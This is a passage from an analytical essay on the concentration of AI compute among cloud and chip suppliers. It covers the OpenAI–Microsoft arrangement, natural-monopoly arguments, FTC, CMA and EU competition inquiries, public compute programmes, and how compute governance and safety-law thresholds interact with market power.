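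The index also doesn't measure the kind of power that the critics worry about most, a supplier's hold over its customers, because it covers only shares within one market. Amazon, for example, supplies much of the compute that Anthropic needs. Synergy now also counts Anthropic as a cloud provider in its own right, with 2% of the market to Amazon's 26%. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two shares, so if Amazon bought Anthropic outright, the index would rise by 2 × 26 × 2 = 104 points, to about 1,460. That is below 1,800, and the merged company's 28% share would be below the guidelines' other trigger of 30%, so the cloud shares alone would raise no presumption against the deal.

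### Several leading models, few suppliers

The strongest evidence against the concentration thesis is the range of companies building the models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which started without data centres of their own, lead the field alongside Google. Meta and xAI have spent heavily to catch up. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the leaders, and Epoch AI thinks demand for them may be surging.

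In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest, using a fraction of the compute. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%. AI chips have also historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the same money buys 2.2 times as much computing after three years, even without better algorithms.

The availability of last year's models for free is a problem for the description of model owners as rentiers, because it makes it hard for them to raise prices. The owner of the best model can still charge a premium to customers who need the best, but only while that model stays ahead.

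In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute argues that DeepSeek changed less than investors feared. Many people believe that DeepSeek trained its model partly on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, a technique called distillation. If so, somebody had to pay for the larger model first. AI Now also points out that even if the final training run is cheap, the model still needs compute to answer questions, and newer "reasoning" models do better when they use more of it for each answer.

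Most businesses that download a large model still have to rent chips to run it, as they would have had to with GPT-3. The hourly price of renting a GPU has risen by about 30% in 2026, even though chips keep improving, because demand has grown faster than supply.

Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that competing models may rely on the same cloud or chip supplier. The leading developers do share suppliers. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has signed deals with Google and Amazon. Anthropic relies mainly on Google and Amazon, and added CoreWeave in April 2026. Google thus rents compute to its two main competitors. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year.

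Having few suppliers is still better than having one. A developer with contracts at four or five clouds can move new work to whichever offers the best terms. A cloud company that has built for one customer also needs that customer to stay. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's compute, had chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If Anthropic left, Amazon would have trouble finding other customers quickly enough to fill it.

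New cloud companies have also appeared. CoreWeave's quarterly cloud revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, and the company joined the top ten, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. But the AI Now Institute notes that when CoreWeave went public in 2025, its financial documents revealed heavy debts and an almost complete dependence on large technology companies such as Microsoft. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

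### How OpenAI loosened its tie to Microsoft

Luitse and Denkena's main example, OpenAI, depended on a single supplier, Microsoft, and became more closely tied to it after 2020. By 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and the only cloud company with the right to sell its customers access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's growing need for compute strained this arrangement, and in January 2025 the two companies revised it so that OpenAI could use other clouds. According to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's intellectual property, the API still ran only on Azure, and Microsoft was due 20% of OpenAI's revenue and up to $92 billion of its future profits. Microsoft could also effectively block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, while OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology.

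The revenue share fits the word "rent" better than the API fees of 2020 did, because it can rise when OpenAI raises its prices, without Microsoft running any more chips. But Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI when the company's prospects were uncertain, and investors normally expect a return for that risk. It is hard to say how much of the 20% is a reward for risk and how much reflects OpenAI's lack of alternatives when it signed.

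OpenAI has since signed cloud deals with Google, in 2025, and Amazon, in February 2026. By May, Amazon was selling access to OpenAI's models through Bedrock, its API service. Microsoft still runs OpenAI's models for Azure customers, which Epoch AI estimates adds about 25% to the compute behind OpenAI's products. OpenAI earns money from this additional compute but does not control it.

The exclusive deal at the centre of the 2021 article therefore lasted only a few years. OpenAI stopped depending on one company by becoming a very large customer of several, which would be harder for a smaller developer.

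### Does scale have to produce a monopoly?

The economic case for expecting concentration starts with fixed costs, which a company pays however many customers it has. Suppose training a competitive model costs $1 billion. A company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each of them, and one with 10 million has to recover $100. The larger company can charge less and still make more money, which it can spend on the next model. If this advantage holds however large the company grows, one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two, which economists call a natural monopoly.

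Vipra and Myers West claim that one or a few firms monopolise compute at key points in the supply chain, citing a 2023 Brookings Institution paper on the market for foundation models by Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek. Rising chip costs can lead to this concentration. The cost of designing chips was growing by 24% a year and the cost of making them by 11%, while sales across the semiconductor market grew by only 7%. Over ten years at those rates, design costs would rise more than eightfold and sales would roughly double, so the market could support fewer designers. Vipra and Myers West add that costs may soon be too high for even a natural monopoly to recover.

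Srnicek (2020), in *Data, Compute, Labour*, adds a feedback loop. A company with more compute can run more experiments and retrain its models sooner when the world changes. It can also attract researchers who want to work at that scale, and try ideas that others won't be able to afford for years. These advantages improve its products, and the revenue pays for more compute.

Srnicek also reports the opposing view, which he associates with Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, and the economists Jason Furman and Robert Seamans. They doubted that data leads to winner-takes-all markets, because more data does not necessarily mean more economic value. For most purposes, a model that is 95% accurate is worth little more than one that is 94% accurate. Google had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound where it applies. The three economists were writing about data,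 and Srnicek replies that compute and skilled labour matter too. But the same reasoning should apply to compute if extra chips also bring only small improvements.

Small improvements matter more when a task has many steps. For a single question, one percentage point is easy to ignore, but an AI agent may have to get 20 steps right in a row. If mistakes at each step are independent, a system that is 95% reliable per step finishes 36% of such tasks, and one that is 94% reliable finishes 29%. As agents do more of the work, customers have more reason to pay for the best model, which weakens the sceptics' argument.

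A different objection is that much of the cost of AI isn't fixed. Once hundreds of millions of people use a model, running it can cost more than training it did. Running costs rise with the number of customers, so a company can't reduce them per customer just by growing. Vipra and Myers West quote one cloud provider's estimate that business customers already spent at least as much of their computing budgets on running models as on training them.

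Fixed costs also matter less in a growing market. A company needs a certain amount of revenue to pay for a leading model, and more companies can reach that amount as total revenue grows. Three or four leading developers, with others not far behind, is roughly what one would expect when fixed costs and the market are both very large. Chip manufacturing has come much closer to a natural monopoly.

### Did the argument need weak demand?

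In its 2025 report, the AI Now Institute described companies pouring billions into "an unproven technology with little market demand". It also thought OpenAI was unlikely to make money from ChatGPT's users.

The first claim has held up poorly. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Spending on cloud services specific to generative AI was growing by 165% a year in mid-2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. By the third quarter, the whole cloud market was 55% larger than a year earlier.

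AI Now's doubts about the business model may yet prove right, because a company with many customers and high revenue can still fail to make a profit if it has paid too much for its data centres. Spending on AI chips and data centres was heading for almost $1 trillion a year in 2026 and was taking up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the build-out.

The claim about concentration can hold even when demand is strong. AI Now argues that cloud companies gain whether compute stays scarce or becomes cheap. If it stays scarce, they control the supply. If it becomes cheap, people use more of it, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. For example, if the price of a task halves and people run three times as many, total spending rises by half. Strong demand makes both outcomes more likely.

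It also removes one of AI Now's reasons for expecting the largest companies to win, which was that only they could afford to lose money for years while looking for a use for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic can now pay for a growing share of their compute from sales, and those sales help them raise more from investors. This makes them less dependent on the cloud companies than they were in 2023. It does little for a university or a start-up with no revenue, which has to rent the same chips at prices that the two companies' demand has probably helped push up.

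## What does the argument imply for competition policy and AI governance?

In response to concentrated compute, competition authorities have investigated the companies that own it, and several governments are paying for compute of their own. Some researchers want regulators to use bottlenecks in the chip supply chain to oversee dangerous AI. That would become harder if competition policy created many more suppliers.

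### AI Now's proposals to the FTC

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, was collecting comments on the cloud industry. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, urged the FTC to explore "structural interventions" in the largest cloud companies and their AI products. Such interventions change what a company owns, for example by making it sell a division. The submission cites "Stochastic Parrots" and Whittaker's essay but not "The Great Transformer", so nothing in it shows that Luitse and Denkena influenced the proposals.

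The case for separation is that cloud companies have a conflict of interest, because they compete with some of the AI developers that rent their chips. When chips are scarce, cloud companies have an incentive to reserve them for their own models or for developers they have invested in. A company that owned only data centres would have no model to favour and nothing to bundle with its servers. Vipra and Myers West also expected separation to make it clearer who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

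They also asked for action under existing law against restrictive licences and tying, in which a company makes customers who want one product take another as well. Their best example is Microsoft, whose Bing search engine supplies other search engines. When it launched a new version of Bing, Microsoft introduced high fees for any of these customers that developed their own alternative to ChatGPT. Their complaint that Nvidia favoured companies that don't design their own chips is less persuasive, because that policy helped new cloud companies such as CoreWeave enter the market.

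In their longer study of compute later that year, Vipra and Myers West listed seven options for competition policy, some of which could work against each other. One is to separate cloud companies from chip design, because a developer who builds on a cloud company's own chips may find it hard to leave. But those chips are among the few alternatives to Nvidia's, so separation could increase dependence on Nvidia. Requiring cloud companies to sell their chips to other clouds would make it easier for developers to switch without removing a competitor to Nvidia.

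Separating AI model development from cloud businesses would stop cloud companies from favouring their own models, but it would not create any new owners of compute. If Google had to sell its AI laboratory, the laboratory would have to rent compute from a cloud company.

Nondiscrimination rules most directly address the problem Luitse and Denkena describe, in which the owner decides who gets access and on what terms. Under such rules, a cloud company would have to serve everyone on equal terms, as a railway carries everyone's freight. But equal terms can still be expensive. A university and OpenAI could face the same hourly price for a chip, and only OpenAI could afford to rent 100,000 of them.

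### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff described the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

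Luitse had to work from product pages and press releases, while the FTC's staff saw non-public documents, so their report is better evidence of how cloud companies and AI developers depend on each other. The cloud companies received large stakes in the developers and rights to some of their revenue. To varying degrees, they also gained exclusivity, consultation rights and ways to influence the developers. The developers got compute at a discount.

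The developers also had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which the staff call "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers. The cloud company gets shares worth $4 billion and receives $3 billion back as revenue, minus the cost of running the servers. An investor without data centres can't make the same offer as cheaply.

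The FTC staff were concerned that cloud companies might limit other developers' access to compute, and that exclusivity clauses and technical differences could make it expensive for a partner to leave. They also noted that a cloud company can learn about its partner's finances, customers and methods, and could use this to build competing products. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need.

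The report is more cautious. It does not assess whether anyone broke the law, and its authors say it is not a formal legal or economic analysis. It also covers two of the world's largest AI developers, which could bargain for better terms than most cloud customers.

Two of the FTC's Republican commissioners agreed with the report only in part. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that AI could drive innovation, economic growth and productivity. But President Trump and the Republican commissioners had all called for more enforcement against large technology companies, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*.

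### The UK and EU cloud inquiries

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published an initial report on foundation models in September 2023. As Vipra and Myers West summarise it, the CMA found that many companies worked at several levels of the industry or had links through partnerships and investments. It expected access to compute to be key to how concentrated the market became.

In July 2025 a separate UK inquiry, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, recommended that the authority consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status". A 2024 law created this status, which allows the CMA to set rules for how a company behaves in a particular market. According to BTW Media's *CMA pushes SMS status for AWS and Microsoft in UK cloud probe*, both companies replied that the CMA had disregarded "clear evidence of robust competition".

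In March 2026 the CMA decided not to prioritise those cloud investigations. Microsoft and Amazon had offered voluntary changes to make their clouds work better with others and to reduce egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called this a surprise and asked whether the CMA was making too little use of its new powers.

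In October the CMA concluded that both companies could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software, but not in cloud. In November it began asking developers how they use access-control tools and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. These are the kind of technical ties Luitse described.

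The European Commission has gone further under the Digital Markets Act, which places special obligations on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. In June 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that AWS and Azure were gatekeepers, although neither met the law's numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

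The Commission's reasons included lock-in and high switching costs, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026). The Commission also found that AI tools had become decisive when businesses chose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure were keeping much of the growth from AI within their own systems. These preliminary findings give official support to the critics' view that power over the cloud and power over AI reinforce each other.

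*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to finalize the decision that month. In early December, the Commission was still only expected to do so, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply.

Neither the UK's proposed cloud designations nor the EU's include Google, which has a huge stock of AI chips but ranks third in the cloud market. An authority that looks only at cloud customers can therefore miss some of the power the critics are concerned about.

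### The case for waiting

Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* defends the CMA's lighter approach by arguing that no single company has a monopoly in the cloud, where Google, Oracle, IBM and Alibaba also compete. This is true, but the competition does little to help a customer that is already tied to AWS and would have to rebuild its software to leave.

A better reason for caution is that the industry changes faster than the authorities can act. The UK's cloud investigation took almost 22 months and ended in a recommendation that the CMA then set aside. During that time Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the exclusive arrangement that had worried critics in 2023, so a remedy designed for the old contract could have been out of date by the time it took effect.

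Waiting has drawbacks too, because customers build more of their systems around one cloud every year. Merger control is an easier form of early action, since the companies have not yet combined. The FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the deal in 2022. Rules that make switching cheaper are also fairly safe, because an authority can relax them if competition turns out to be strong, whereas a break-up of Google or Amazon would be much harder to reverse.

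### Public compute

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a plan to give researchers shared access to compute, data and technical support. A 2020 law required the National Science Foundation to develop it. The final plan, published in 2023, called for at least 18 providers, partly to prevent any one of them from capturing the programme.

AI Now objects that the NAIRR could pay the very companies it is supposed to make researchers less dependent on. Because compute was so scarce, Vipra and Myers West thought the NAIRR would probably need a contract with one of the large cloud companies. The bill then before Congress did not require the NAIRR to work across several clouds, so researchers could have become tied to one.

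The objection is reasonable, but the programme could still help with the problem Whittaker describes. If the government pays, a researcher has less to fear from criticising Amazon, even if the work runs on Amazon's machines.

Governments can also own the computers used to train AI models. France funded the Jean Zay supercomputer, on which the BigScience project trained BLOOM, a large open language model. But Vipra and Myers West point out that the developers still had a revenue-sharing agreement with AWS to keep using its resources. A public supercomputer can provide the compute to train a model without providing the compute to serve its users.

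In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). This is less than the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because a data centre lasts for years and OpenAI mostly spends its money on renting machines. Still, the gigafactories are more likely to give European researchers and companies an alternative than to match the largest American developers.

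They would also need chips from the same few suppliers. The United States tried to change this part of the supply chain with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors. TSMC, already the dominant manufacturer, planned a $40 billion investment in Arizona, but the chips made there would still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Vipra and Myers West warn that such subsidies can strengthen the leading companies and change only where their factories are.

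### Why compute governance makes use of concentration

Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why compute is easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and whoever holds it can stop others from using it. Officials can also count chips, and large clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts of power, even before cooling.

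Concentration in chipmaking and cloud computing makes it practical to oversee the training of large models. Because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, regulators could register each chip when it leaves the factory and record each change of owner. A few cloud companies own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. If these companies had to verify their customers' identities and report very large training runs, a regulator could learn about most such runs from them. If there were hundreds of chipmakers and cloud companies, developers could seek out the ones with the weakest controls.

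Compute governance therefore gives governments a reason to value the bottlenecks that critics want to remove. It could also add to the cloud companies' power, because they would be checking on customers that compete with them. FTC staff were already worried about how much these companies could learn from their partners.

Sastry and colleagues warn that companies could capture the regulator and use the state for their own ends, and that governments with more control over compute could suppress dissent or make poor economic decisions. A system for switching off chips remotely could also become a target for attackers.

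Their main safeguard is to limit the rules to very large amounts of AI compute. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so regulators could leave almost all computing alone. They would restrict access to compute in advance only where the possible harm is too great to deal with afterwards. Other safeguards include protecting privacy, reviewing the rules often and giving those affected due process.

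These measures would do more to protect ordinary users from the state than to protect AI developers from cloud companies. Sastry and colleagues say that narrowing the compute divide may become important, and they discuss subsidised access for universities and poorer countries. But they also explore a limit on how many AI chips companies may produce each year. They acknowledge that this would probably raise prices, which would hurt those groups and others who already struggle to afford compute.

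The conflict between a chip registry and competition policy is narrow. The registry depends on there being few chipmakers, while most of AI Now's proposals are about how cloud companies treat their customers. For example, a rule against cloud companies favouring their own models would not add chip factories for regulators to monitor.

Open-weight models help competition because customers can run them without the developer's permission, but this also makes them difficult to control. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. Rules for very large data centres would not have covered that work.

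### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Safety rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying with them is fixed. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies can also afford more lobbyists to influence the rules.

Legislators can avoid some of this by exempting smaller companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies its main duties to frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold. Costs on this scale are unlikely to decide who can compete with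 OpenAI or Google, and start-ups below the threshold avoid them.

However, the exemption ends just as a company becomes large enough to challenge the leaders. Heavier duties would worsen this problem. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

Other rules use a compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting this much compute would cost at least $100 million, more than any university laboratory or start-up would spend. But if chips become 30% more cost-effective every year, a $100 million training run will cost about $27 million after five years. A fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller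 developers, which is one reason Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review such limits often.

A revenue threshold can miss a company that has raised billions from investors and trained a powerful model before selling much. Small models can also be dangerous, so the executive order set a limit a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained on biological sequences, which might help someone design a weapon.

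Some organisations focused mainly on AI safety share the critics' concern about market power. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in advanced AI development in 2023, has raised it in submissions on competition. But more competition does not automatically make AI safer. AI Now hopes that separating cloud companies from their AI businesses would reduce "toxic competition", its term for the rush to release products without adequate testing. This seems optimistic because OpenAI and Anthropic face the same pressure without owning a cloud platform. Safety rules that apply to all the leading developers could do more, because a company that spent longer on testing would be less likely to lose customers to one that skipped it.
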